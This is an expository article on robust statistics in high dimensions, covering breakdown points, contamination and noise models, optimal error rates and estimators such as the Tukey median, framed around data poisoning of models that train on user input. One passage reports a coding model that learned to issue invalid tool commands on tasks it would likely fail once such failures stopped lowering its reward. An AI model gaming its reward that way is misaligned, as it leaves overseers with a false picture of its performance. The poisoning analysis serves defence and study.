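# Robust High-Dimensional Statistics and the Share of Bad Data a Learning System Can Tolerate

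## Learning from data that may be partly false

Robust statistics studies how to estimate a quantity when some of the data are false. The false data may come from accidents, such as a misplaced decimal point or a faulty sensor, or from someone who wants the estimate to be wrong. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) treats innocent curation errors and deliberate poisoning as one problem, contamination. In either case, the statistician must produce an estimate without knowing which entries are false.

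Robust statistics goes back to the 1960s, but methods that can handle many measurements per data point in a reasonable time date only from 2016. They matter to machine learning because training a model consists largely of taking averages over data, and some developers now train their models on whatever users type in. These developers need to know how much of that input can be bad before it damages the model.

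### One false number in ten

The ten numbers 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 have a mean of 6.5. Their median, the midpoint of the two middle values, is also 6.5. If somebody replaces the 9 with 900, the mean jumps to 95.6, but the median stays at 6.5 because the two middle values are still 6 and 7. The other nine numbers add up to 56, so a saboteur can make the mean equal any value m by replacing the 9 with 10m − 56. For a mean of 1,000, the false entry is 9,944. In contrast, the median stays between 6 and 7 no matter which single entry the saboteur replaces or what value they use.

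The share of false entries is the contamination fraction, ε (epsilon), which is 0.1 here. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call the points that come from the distribution of interest (the pattern of chance that produces honest data) inliers and the rest outliers. Whether a point is an outlier in this sense depends only on its origin, whereas in everyday speech an outlier is a value that sticks out. If the saboteur had replaced the 9 with a 7, that 7 would also be an outlier, although nobody could pick it out of the list.

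The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of contaminated data at which a saboteur can make its error as large as they like. For the mean of n numbers it is 1/n, which is 1/10 in the example. For the median of ten numbers it is 5/10. If the saboteur replaces four entries, the median stays within the range of the six original entries that remain. If the saboteur replaces five with enormous values, one of the two middle values is enormous, and so is their midpoint, the median. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. Some texts instead define it as the largest fraction at which the error stays bounded. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses this definition,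 which gives 0 for the mean and 0.4 for the median of ten.

No sensible estimator is reliable once half the data are false. The MIT notes prove this for every estimator that shifts with the data, meaning that adding 1,000 to each number adds 1,000 to the estimate. To see why, suppose five of ten numbers lie near 6 and five near 1,006. The true numbers may all have been near 6 before someone moved half of them up, or all near 1,006 before someone moved half of them down. The list looks the same either way, so any estimate is wrong by about 500 or more in at least one of the two cases. The gap between the groups could be any size, so the error has no limit.

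The breakdown point is a coarse measure, though. It marks the share of bad data at which the error becomes unlimited, but doesn't measure the error below that share. If the saboteur replaces the four lowest of the ten numbers with huge values, the median moves from 6.5 to 8.5, which is far from breakdown but may still be too large an error. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%. For a learning system, the distance between the estimate and the truth at a given ε is usually more useful.

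### Points with many coordinates

Most data points consist of more than one number. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension, d, is how many it has. When d = 2, a vector is a point on a map, so (3, 4) lies three steps east and four steps north of the origin. The Euclidean distance between two points is the straight-line distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In any dimension, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The mean of a set of vectors is the average of each coordinate taken separately, so the mean of (0, 0) and (3, 4) is (1.5, 2). As with single numbers, one false vector can move the mean anywhere.

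The spread of a set of numbers can be measured by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For vectors, the variance depends on the direction in which it is measured. For example, the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean (0, 0). To find their variance in a given direction, we draw a line through the mean in that direction, project each point onto it at a right angle, and compute the variance of the positions along the line. Along the north-east diagonal, the positions are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, with variance 4. Along the south-east diagonal, they are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, with variance 1. Along the east–west axis, the variance is 2.5.

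The covariance matrix, Σ, holds all these variances in one table. For the four points its rows are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The two entries of 2.5 are the variances along the axes, and 1.5 is the average product of the two coordinates, measured from their means. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise together. For any direction v = (v₁, v₂) of length 1, the variance is vᵀΣv, which here is 2.5v₁² + 3v₁v₂ + 2.5v₂². An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is how many times longer the matrix makes it. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so the north-east diagonal is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. This is the largest eigenvalue, so the diagonal is called the top eigenvector. The top eigenvector of a covariance matrix is always the direction of largest variance.

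Many theorems assume a covariance bound σ², meaning that the honest points have variance at most σ² in every direction. Equivalently, no eigenvalue of their covariance matrix exceeds σ² (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026, *Robust Statistics*). The four points above satisfy this bound with σ² = 4.

Directions matter because a false point can look ordinary in each coordinate and still be unusual along another direction. Suppose a saboteur adds the point (2, −2). Both coordinates also occur among the honest points, but along the south-east diagonal the new point lies at 2.83, twice as far out as any honest one. A sketch would show this in two dimensions, but nobody can inspect every direction in a thousand. Filtering, the field's main technique since 2016, uses the top eigenvector to find a direction worth inspecting with little computation.

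Finding efficient robust estimators for high-dimensional data took more than fifty years. By Huber's account, John Tukey was apparently the first to recognize, in a 1960 paper, how badly some standard procedures react to slight departures from their assumptions. Tukey worried most about "indetectable or barely detectable" departures, since people would notice the gross ones. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprint 1992), studied a normal distribution mixed with contamination and found estimators, intermediate between mean and median, that are in a precise sense the most robust for large samples. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards it as the founding paper. In many dimensions the obstacle was computation. Tukey's own generalization of the median, a point deep inside the data from every direction, is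 robust but NP-hard to compute, so in practice it can't be used beyond a few dimensions. Some easier methods tolerate little contamination. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, showed that various estimators that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points no higher than 1/(d + 1), which is less than one in a thousand when the dimension d is 1,000. In 1997 Huber complained, in a passage that Kamath quotes, that a practical method should handle "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so" and that this seemed to exclude every recent proposal. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, found an efficient algorithm whose error grows with dimension only as √(log d), where earlier efficient methods had managed √d at best. For a million coordinates, that is a factor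 of about 4 instead of 1,000. They ran it on 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the error's dependence on dimension altogether.

### Training as repeated averaging

A model such as a neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, of which a large language model has billions. To train it, a developer needs a loss, a score for how badly the model does on one example. The gradient of that loss is a vector with one coordinate per weight, and it specifies how the loss on that example would respond to a small change in each weight. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, averages the gradients of n examples and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

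θ_new = θ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here θ is the vector of weights, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and γ is the step size, a small number. The computer then calculates the gradients at the new weights and repeats the update, often many thousands of times.

The fraction in that formula is a mean, so one extreme value can change it greatly. Suppose a model has two weights and the batch has ten examples. Nine correct examples have gradient (1, 0) and a false one has gradient (1, 500). The average is (1, 50), and with a step size of 0.01 the weights change by (−0.01, −0.5). Nearly all the change is in the second weight, which the correct examples alone would not have changed. *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (2017) starts from this problem with ordinary gradient descent, which relies on a sample mean that errant observations easily sway.

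Reweighting the contributions in advance does not help. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) considered training spread over many computers, some of which may send arbitrary vectors instead of genuine gradients. They proved that no update rule based on a linear combination of the vectors tolerates even one such computer. As with the ten numbers, when the weights are fixed, whoever controls one term can choose its value to bring the total to any target. This setting is harsher than a chat service because a faulty computer sends its vector directly. A user supplies only text or a rating, and the gradient is computed from that and the model's current weights, so there may be some vectors a user can't produce.

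Replacing the average with a better estimator does help. A developer wants to follow the mean gradient over the whole distribution of honest examples, and the n gradients in a batch are samples from which to estimate it. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) treats this as the problem of estimating the mean of a vector, and a robust estimate can go straight into the update formula. If the estimate is within a distance δ of the true mean gradient, one step leaves the weights within γδ of where the true gradient would have put them. These errors might add up or die out over a whole run, and the paper derives conditions under which the final weights are still accurate. This is why so much of the theory concerns estimating means. Kamath describes mean estimation as a building block of gradient descent and linear regression, and as a prerequisite for understanding almost any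 other kind of inference.

### Models that learn from their users

Developers have usually trained a model, released it, and left its weights unchanged until the next version. A self-updating model is a deployed model whose operator keeps changing the weights by training on what its users write, do or rate. The coding tool Cursor has one in production, called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes its update cycle. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns the users' responses into reward signals, uses these to calculate how to adjust all the weights, tests the updated model for regressions, and releases it, as often as every five hours.

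Such a loop can go wrong even without hostile users. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer lowered its reward. The engineers fixed this by counting the invalid commands as negative examples. Defending a model by discarding suspicious data can create a similar problem.

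Each round also affects the next. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar cycle of deployment, collection and training, and relies on better models generating better data. Bad lessons can also carry over between rounds. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let small language models work on simulated tasks by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping benchmark, the share of failed attempts among the accepted lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the model's final performance. One version of the judge, which read users' reactions, misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night's training. On a second benchmark, where the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their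 task, 80% of what the model learned from was failures for which customers had thanked it, a contamination fraction of 0.8 without any adversary. The models were tiny by current standards, and a correlation across runs with different judges may partly reflect other differences between those judges. Clean data was not sufficient either, since models whose lessons were correct but scarce also declined in longer runs.

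If courtesy can do this, a hostile minority might do worse. Suppose a share ε of a self-updating model's input comes from people who want to change the model. Let θ be the weights that honest input alone would have produced and θ′ the weights the operator gets. How far apart can θ and θ′ be after one update, and after hundreds? How differently can the model behave? Answering the first question does not answer the second, because a small change in the weights might reverse one response and leave almost all the others unchanged. Both answers depend on what the hostile users can do, for example whether they see the honest data before choosing their own, and whether they can remove honest data as well as add their own.

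## What the contaminating party is allowed to do

Every theorem about contaminated data assumes an adversary, a term used even when the contamination is accidental. Depending on the theorem, the adversary can add false points, delete genuine ones, see the genuine data first, or do some combination of these. An adversary who can do all three does more harm with 5% of the data than one with fewer powers, so a figure for the tolerable fraction means little unless it states what the adversary can do.

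The models are easiest to compare on one example. A statistician wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, or bell curve, from 1,000 independent draws. The true mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Without contamination, the average of the draws typically misses the true mean by about 0.03. The contamination fraction ε is 5%, or about 50 points.

### Adding and deleting

In Huber contamination, the adversary chooses a distribution Q, which can be anything, and every data point is then an independent draw from the mixture

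(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the honest distribution. In the example each draw has a 5% chance of coming from Q, so the number of false points varies, usually between 36 and 64. The honest draws remain a fair sample of P and still average about 0. If Q produces values near −2, which hardly stand out, the mean falls to 0.05 × (−2) = −0.10.

An adversary who can only delete data does about as much damage. Suppose they remove the 50 largest of 1,000 draws. These lie above roughly 1.645, the value that 5% of a standard normal exceeds, and average 2.06. They sum to about 103, so the other 950 sum to about −103 and average −0.11. Every remaining value is genuine, and a search for outliers would find nothing to remove.

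Contamination in total variation distance lets the adversary both remove and add probability. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is also the smallest share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary picks any distribution P′ within distance ε of P, and the statistician receives independent draws from P′. In the example, the adversary can cut off the top 5% of the bell curve and put that 5% near −2, which brings the mean to about (−103 − 100)/1,000 = −0.20. Every Huber mixture lies within distance ε of P, so this model includes Huber's. Huber's model does not include the cut-off curve, because a Huber mixture keeps at least 95% of the honest density everywhere and the cut-off curve has zero density above 1.645.

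Strong contamination also lets the adversary see the data. As Diakonikolas and Kane define it, the adversary inspects n honest samples drawn from P, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Here the adversary replaces the 50 largest values actually drawn with values near −2, which again gives a mean of about −0.20.

The table leaves out sampling error. Its last column gives the furthest an adversary can move the median of a very large sample. For example, if they move the highest 5% of the distribution far below the rest, the median falls to −0.13, the value that 45% of honest draws lie below.

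| Model | Adds false points | Deletes honest points | Sees the draws first | Mean, with any false points near −2 | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | yes | no | no | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Deletion only | no | yes | in some versions | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Total variation | yes | yes | no | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Strong | yes | yes | yes | −0.20 | 0.13 |

### What seeing the data is worth

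An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing how to corrupt it, while an oblivious adversary must choose before the sample is drawn. The last two rows match because seeing the draws lets the adversary exploit only the sampling error. If the honest draws happen to average +0.03, an adaptive adversary will push upwards, to about +0.23. An oblivious adversary has to pick a direction beforehand, so the sampling error is as likely to hurt them as to help them.

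The difference matters in practice because a developer could keep the training data secret. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out that secrecy would be a partial defence against data poisoning if oblivious adversaries, who can't see the honest data, were weaker than adaptive ones, who can. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution takes the same order of samples against either adversary. But Canonne and colleagues proved that secrecy helps with the simpler task of testing whether the mean is 0 or at least α away from 0. An adaptive adversary can force the tester to use on the order of dε²/α⁴ samples. When the dimension d is very large, dε³/α⁴ are enough against an oblivious one, which is about twenty times fewer at ε = 5% if logarithmic factors are ignored. To fool the test, the adversary wants the sum of the false points to line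 up with the sum of the honest ones, but in high dimensions the two sums are almost at right angles unless the adversary has seen the honest points. Testing with fewer samples seems to need an impractically slow algorithm, though, as the paper also gives evidence that fast algorithms need the larger number against either adversary.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that any algorithm that works on n points against an oblivious adversary can be protected against the adaptive version of the same adversary. The method is to collect a much larger sample of m points and run the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. The adversary sees all m points but does not know which n the algorithm will use.

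The proof shows that choosing at random among plans made in advance can nearly reproduce whatever the adaptive adversary achieves. Suppose the honest data are fair coin flips and the adversary may alter half of them. An adaptive adversary can look at the flips and make them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. An oblivious adversary gets the same result by tossing a coin beforehand and committing to all heads or all tails.

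This requires a sample size m that grows as n⁴, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 points would need about 10¹² before the other factors in the bound. Some increase is unavoidable, because Blanc and Valiant also found a task for which an adaptive adversary who can only delete data points raises the required sample from about √k to about k, where k is the number of possible values. Still, the results give a developer little reason to rely on secrecy when estimating means, which is what a training step does.

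### Labelled examples

Learning theory has its own names for these adversaries. In this setting, each example is an input paired with a label, and the learner looks for a rule that predicts labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main models. Under malicious noise at rate η, each example is independently selected with probability η, and the adversary may replace a selected example with any input and label. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to replace, but the number they may replace is random, with the same distribution as under malicious noise.

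Nasty noise is therefore strong contamination for labelled data, except that the number of corrupted points is slightly random. Malicious noise is closer to Huber's model because the adversary can't choose which clean points are replaced. If 50 of the 1,000 draws were chosen at random for replacement, they would include only two or three of the top 50 on average.

How much the extra power matters depends on what the learner may assume. Blanc and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can tolerate malicious noise under any input distribution, then an efficient algorithm can also tolerate nasty noise at the same rate, with somewhat larger error. This is because deleting honest examples amounts to changing the input distribution, which such an algorithm already handles.

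If the learner needs to succeed on only one known distribution, the gap between the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. For a ratio of 100, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm solves despite malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at η/100. In the construction, many of the examples reveal parts of a secret key. A malicious adversary can only contradict the honest examples, and the learner can tell from the conflict that this part of the key is unreliable. A nasty adversary overwrites the honest examples, so the learner sees no conflict. Although the problem is artificial, the gap has the same cause as the missing top 50, which is that deletion also removes the evidence of tampering. For algorithms that simply ignore contradictory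 pairs, the two tolerable rates differ by at most a factor of about two.

A weaker adversary can change labels but not inputs. If they can choose which labels to change, up to a share η, the model is called agnostic noise when they choose before seeing the sample and nasty classification noise when they choose after. If each of the 1,000 draws were labeled "above zero" or "below zero", this adversary could falsify 50 labels but could not change the mean of the draws. Random errors are milder still, because when each label flips independently with the same probability, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any accuracy as long as that probability is clearly below one half. A hostile user who rates a model's answers is close to the label-only adversary, provided they don't also write the prompts.

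### Adversaries with less freedom

Under Huber, total variation and strong contamination, some error remains no matter how much data the statistician collects. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study weaker adversaries, against whom the error can shrink to zero.

One restriction is that the corruption must not depend on the point it affects. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies this for linear regression, where the response is y = x·β + z. The vector x holds d measurements, β is the vector of coefficients to recover, and z is the corruption, which is zero for the honest share 1 − ε of examples. The adversary chooses the distribution of z, but z must be independent of x. This restricts the adversary more than total variation contamination does, where the adversary doesn't see the sample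 but can still plan to alter only large values.

Suppose the 1,000 draws serve as x, in one dimension. With 50 corrupted responses, 950 points lie exactly on a line with slope β. The slope could be recovered even if 950 responses were corrupted. An adversary who could choose the corruptions z based on x might put those 950 points on a line with a different slope. If z is independent of x, the adversary can only scatter the points or shift them onto parallel lines, which still have slope β.

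In d dimensions, about d/(1 − ε) examples are enough to recover β exactly, but the best known efficient algorithms need about d/(1 − ε)². For d = 1,000 and ε = 95%, ignoring constants, that means 20,000 examples versus 400,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the square. They proved this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, though their lower bound grows with √d and they conjecture that it should grow with d.

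Mean-shift contamination applies a similar restriction to estimating a mean. The adversary chooses a centre for each false point, which is then drawn from a normal distribution around that centre with the same spread as the honest data. In the example, the adversary could centre the 50 false points on −2 but couldn't pack them into a narrow spike. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an efficient algorithm that reaches any desired error δ for ε up to 49%. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as d/δ² + 2^(c/δ²) for some constant c, so halving the error quadruples the exponent. No algorithm can avoid that exponential growth, even in one dimension. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) extends the approach to honest data from other distributions,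 provided that their Fourier transforms do not decay too fast.

*Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) introduced realizable contamination, in which the adversary can hide honest points but can't introduce false ones, and the statistician sees that a point is missing. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) describes it through a function r(x), the probability that a draw with value x goes missing. The adversary chooses this function but must keep it between 0 and ε at every value, so they can't simply delete the largest draws. With 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian and ε = 5%, they lower the mean most by hiding each positive draw with probability 5%. About 25 draws go missing and the mean of the rest falls by 0.02, compared with 0.11 if the adversary could delete the 50 largest.

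The cap also lets the error shrink to zero. Hiding lowers the density at any value by at most 5%, but the densities of two bell curves with different means differ by larger and larger factors towards the tails. Far enough out, the difference is too large for hiding to have caused, so the statistician can reject the wrong mean. Rejecting a mean that is wrong by 0.02 takes draws more than about 2.6 above the centre, and one draw in 200 lies that high. For an error of 0.01, the cut-off is about 5.1, and only one draw in seven million lies beyond it. The method works even if ε exceeds one half.

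In high dimensions, computation is also a constraint. The known method that needs the fewest samples examines the tails in every direction, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with the dimension d. Efficient methods use averages of powers of the data instead and need more samples. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed for an error of ρ at a fixed ε at roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) in principle and d^(1/ρ²) for efficient algorithms. With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants, that is about 55,000 samples compared with 10¹². The gap depends on the task, since the paper also gives an efficient method for linear regression with hidden examples that comes close to the theoretical optimum.

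Evidence for such gaps covers only certain families of algorithms. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, warn that lower bounds for statistical query algorithms are sometimes too pessimistic. In one problem, recovering a hidden pattern with p coordinates from noisy data, these bounds imply that at least p³ samples are needed, but a known efficient method needs only about p².

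### A fixed share and a single honest distribution

Huber, total variation and strong contamination all take ε, the share of bad data, to be a fixed number below one half. The exceptions above, oblivious regression and realizable contamination, tolerate a bad majority only because their adversaries are so restricted. Other methods that tolerate one need extra information, such as a few trusted samples. The share is measured over the dataset that the algorithm receives. If 1,000 of 20,000 examples are false, ε is 5% overall. But if a developer trains on them in 20 batches of 1,000, all the false examples could arrive in the same batch, where ε would be 100%.

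These models also assume that the honest points are independent draws from a single distribution P. That holds by construction for 1,000 draws from a standard normal. Honest users differ in language, purpose and taste, but P could be a mixture over all of them if each data point came from a user chosen independently at random. When one user sends 200 messages in an afternoon, those points are related, which violates the independence assumption.

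## The smallest error that can be guaranteed, and why simple estimators miss it

With clean data, a statistician can make the error as small as they like by collecting more. The average of n draws with variance 1 typically misses the true mean by about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million draws. If 1% of the draws are false, though, a bigger sample also contains more false draws, and beyond some size extra data stop helping. The error that remains depends on what the statistician knows about the genuine data and, in high dimensions, on how much computation they can use.

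### Two true means, one dataset

Suppose the honest data follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the contamination is Huber's with ε = 1%, and the true mean is either −0.0127 (density p₋) or +0.0127 (density p₊). The curve p₊ is slightly higher than p₋ to the right of zero and slightly lower to the left.

If the true mean is −0.0127, the adversary draws the false points from the gap between the curves on the right, p₊ − p₋, rescaled into a probability distribution. If the true mean is +0.0127, they use the mirror image on the left. Either way, the statistician receives draws from the density

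f(x) = 0.99 · max(p₋(x), p₊(x))

In the first case, the honest draws contribute 0.99 · p₋(x) everywhere, and the false ones raise this to 0.99 · p₊(x) to the right of zero. This increase takes a total probability of 0.01, which is all the adversary is allowed. If the two means were further apart, the increase would take more than 0.01.

Even with an infinite sample, the statistician would learn only f, which is the same in both cases. The best answer is 0, which is off by 0.0127 standard deviations whichever mean is true. The false points would also be hard to spot, because they lie 1.25 from zero on average and about 99% of them lie within 3.

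Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, do this calculation for any small ε and get a floor on the error of √(π/2) · ε, or about 1.25ε. The floor doubles to about 2.5ε if the adversary can also delete honest points, as under total variation and strong contamination. At ε = 1%, that floor is 0.025, because such an adversary can make bell curves centred at −0.025 and +0.025 both look like a standard normal. In one dimension, the median of a large sample reaches both floors, so no other method could improve on its guarantee by more than a tiny amount.

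Sampling error falls to 0.0127 at about 6,200 draws, and beyond that, contamination is the larger source of error. In d dimensions the sampling error is about √(d/n), so with d = 10,000, reaching the same level takes about 62 million draws. Verchand and colleagues note that Huber contamination prevents the error from shrinking to zero for covariances and linear regression coefficients, as it does for means.

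All this assumes that ε is known, but a developer can rarely count the false inputs. Not knowing ε doesn't change the median, which doesn't use it, but makes it harder to say how accurate the median is. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study confidence sets, regions that contain the true mean with high probability, for Gaussian data with an unknown share of Huber contamination. They prove that these regions have to be substantially wider than the error of the best estimator. Finding a narrow region is also slow, because their practical method needs about d^m samples, up to a constant in the exponent, for a width of order 1/√m, so halving the width quadruples the exponent.

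### How much the honest data may vary

The floor of 1.25ε assumes that the statistician knows the exact shape of the honest distribution. If its tails can vary, false points in them can go undetected. Sub-Gaussian distributions are those whose tails thin out at least as fast as a normal distribution's in every direction. Suppose the statistician knows only that the honest data are sub-Gaussian, and the observed data look exactly like a standard normal. The honest distribution could be a standard normal without its top 1%, which the adversary has supplied, or one without its bottom 1%. The honest means would then be −0.027 and +0.027 respectively, so the floor is at least 0.027, about twice the Gaussian floor.

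The smallest error that can be guaranteed is even larger if the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1. Suppose 99% of the data are 0 and 1% are 10. Every honest point may be 0, in which case the adversary added all the tens. Or 1% of the honest points may be 10, and the adversary added zeros and tens in the same proportions. The honest variance is 0 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so both fit the assumption. The honest mean is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

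These examples follow the same calculation. If a share ε of the honest data could lie at a distance t from the rest, nobody can tell whether points at that distance are honest or false, and the mean is uncertain by about εt. A covariance bound of σ² requires εt² to be at most σ², so t can be as large as σ/√ε and the uncertainty is σ√ε. Some theorems instead bound the k-th moment, the average of |x − μ|ᵏ in each direction, where μ is the mean. The variance is the case k = 2. If the k-th moment is at most 1, t can reach ε^(−1/k), and the uncertainty is ε^(1−1/k). With sub-Gaussian tails, t is only about √log(1/ε).

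Diakonikolas and Kane show that, given enough data and unlimited computing time, estimators reach these rates up to constant factors, so the rates are optimal. Without any such assumption the error has no limit, because a rare honest value could be anywhere. The table sets all the hidden constants to one and takes σ = 1, with natural logarithms, so it is a guide to orders of magnitude. (For Gaussian data under Huber contamination, the true constant is about 1.25.)

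| Assumption on the honest data | Optimal rate | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.0026 |
| Four bounded moments (k = 4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.0056 |
| Bounded covariance | σ√ε | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

The assumptions matter more when the error has to be small. By the same formulas, a developer who needs an error below 0.01 could tolerate 1% false data if the honest data are Gaussian, about 0.4% if they have sub-Gaussian tails, 0.2% if they have four bounded moments, and 0.01% if the only assumption is bounded covariance. Removing 90% of the false data cuts the error by a factor of ten in the Gaussian case, but only by a factor of about three in the bounded-covariance case.

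### Surviving contamination and being accurate under it

The breakdown point doesn't measure the floors above, which concern bias, the error that remains at lower contamination fractions even with unlimited data. On Gaussian data with Huber contamination, the median's bias can reach 0.0127 standard deviations at ε = 1%, 0.14 at 10%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%, all below its breakdown point.

When the corrupted share is close to one half, the number of data points also matters again. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) proves that an adversary who corrupts k of N points can make the problem at least as hard as estimating the mean from N − 2k clean points. With 490 corrupted points out of 1,000, N − 2k is 20.

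In many dimensions, the estimator with the higher breakdown point can also have the larger bias. *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector* (Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan, 2022) compares several estimators, including the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, and the geometric median, which is the location with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Both have a breakdown point of 1/2, but on Gaussian data their bias is of order ε√d. The Tukey median has a breakdown point of only 1/3, but its bias is of order ε whatever the dimension. The paper also presents an efficient estimator with both a breakdown point of 1/2 and a bias of order ε√(log(1/ε) · log d), provided the covariance is known at least approximately. With d = 10,000, ε = 1% and the constant set to one, that is 0.065, compared with 1 for ε√d.

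### One cluster that defeats three estimators

The factor √d comes from many small errors that all point the same way. Suppose d = 10,000, ε = 1%, and each coordinate of the honest points is an independent standard normal. The adversary puts all the false points at (1, 1, …, 1). Each coordinate of a false point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary.

Distance pruning discards the points that lie too far from the centre and averages the rest. The squared distance of an honest point from the mean is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about √10,000 = 100. Nearly all the honest points lie between 98 and 102. The false points lie at exactly 100, so no cut-off removes them without also removing about half the honest points. If the false points stay, they move the average by 0.01 in every coordinate, which gives a total error of √(10,000 × 0.01²)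 = 1, about 80 times the floor of 0.0127.

The coordinate-wise median does slightly worse. In each coordinate, the bad 1% of the data sits at 1, above the centre, and moves the median by 0.0127, the same as if those points were at a million. Each coordinate's estimate is about as accurate as possible, so the method would suit someone who cares only about the largest error in any one coordinate. It fails on Euclidean distance because the errors accumulate to 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27 over 10,000 coordinates.

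If each data point pulls the estimate towards itself with a force of one unit, the geometric median is the point where the forces balance. The false points all pull along the same diagonal, with a combined force of 0.01 per data point. The genuine points surround the centre at a distance of 100, so their pulls nearly cancel. If the estimate moves a distance s along the diagonal, they pull it back with a force of only about 0.99 × s/100 per data point. The forces balance at s ≈ 1.01.

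All three errors grow in proportion to √d. With a billion coordinates, as in a small language model's gradient, √d is about 31,600, and the same cluster would move the pruned average by about 316 standard deviations of a single coordinate.

Yet the cluster is easy to see along the diagonal, where nearly all the honest points lie within 4 of the centre and the false ones all lie at 100. The false points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100, and the filter uses this increase to find them.

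### The Tukey median

The Tukey median avoids the factor √d because it considers every direction at once. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

A short argument shows why dimension drops out. In a very large sample with ε = 1%, every cut through the true mean has half of the honest 99% on each side, so the true mean has a depth of at least 0.495. The Tukey median is at least as deep. Now take any location at a distance s from the true mean, and cut through it at right angles to the line that joins the two. The far side contains a share 1 − Φ(s) of the honest points, where Φ(s) is the share of a standard normal below s. At most, it also contains all the false points. A depth of 0.495 therefore requires

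0.99 · (1 − Φ(s)) + 0.01 ≥ 0.495

This holds only if s is at most about 0.025, however many coordinates there are. The coordinate-wise median from the example, at a distance of 1.27, has a depth of only about 0.11, because a cut through it across the diagonal leaves 89% of the data on one side.

The drawback is still its NP-hardness. A method that was fast on every dataset would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems, and few experts expect such solutions to exist. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, note that this hardness concerns worst-case data, and real data may be easier to handle.

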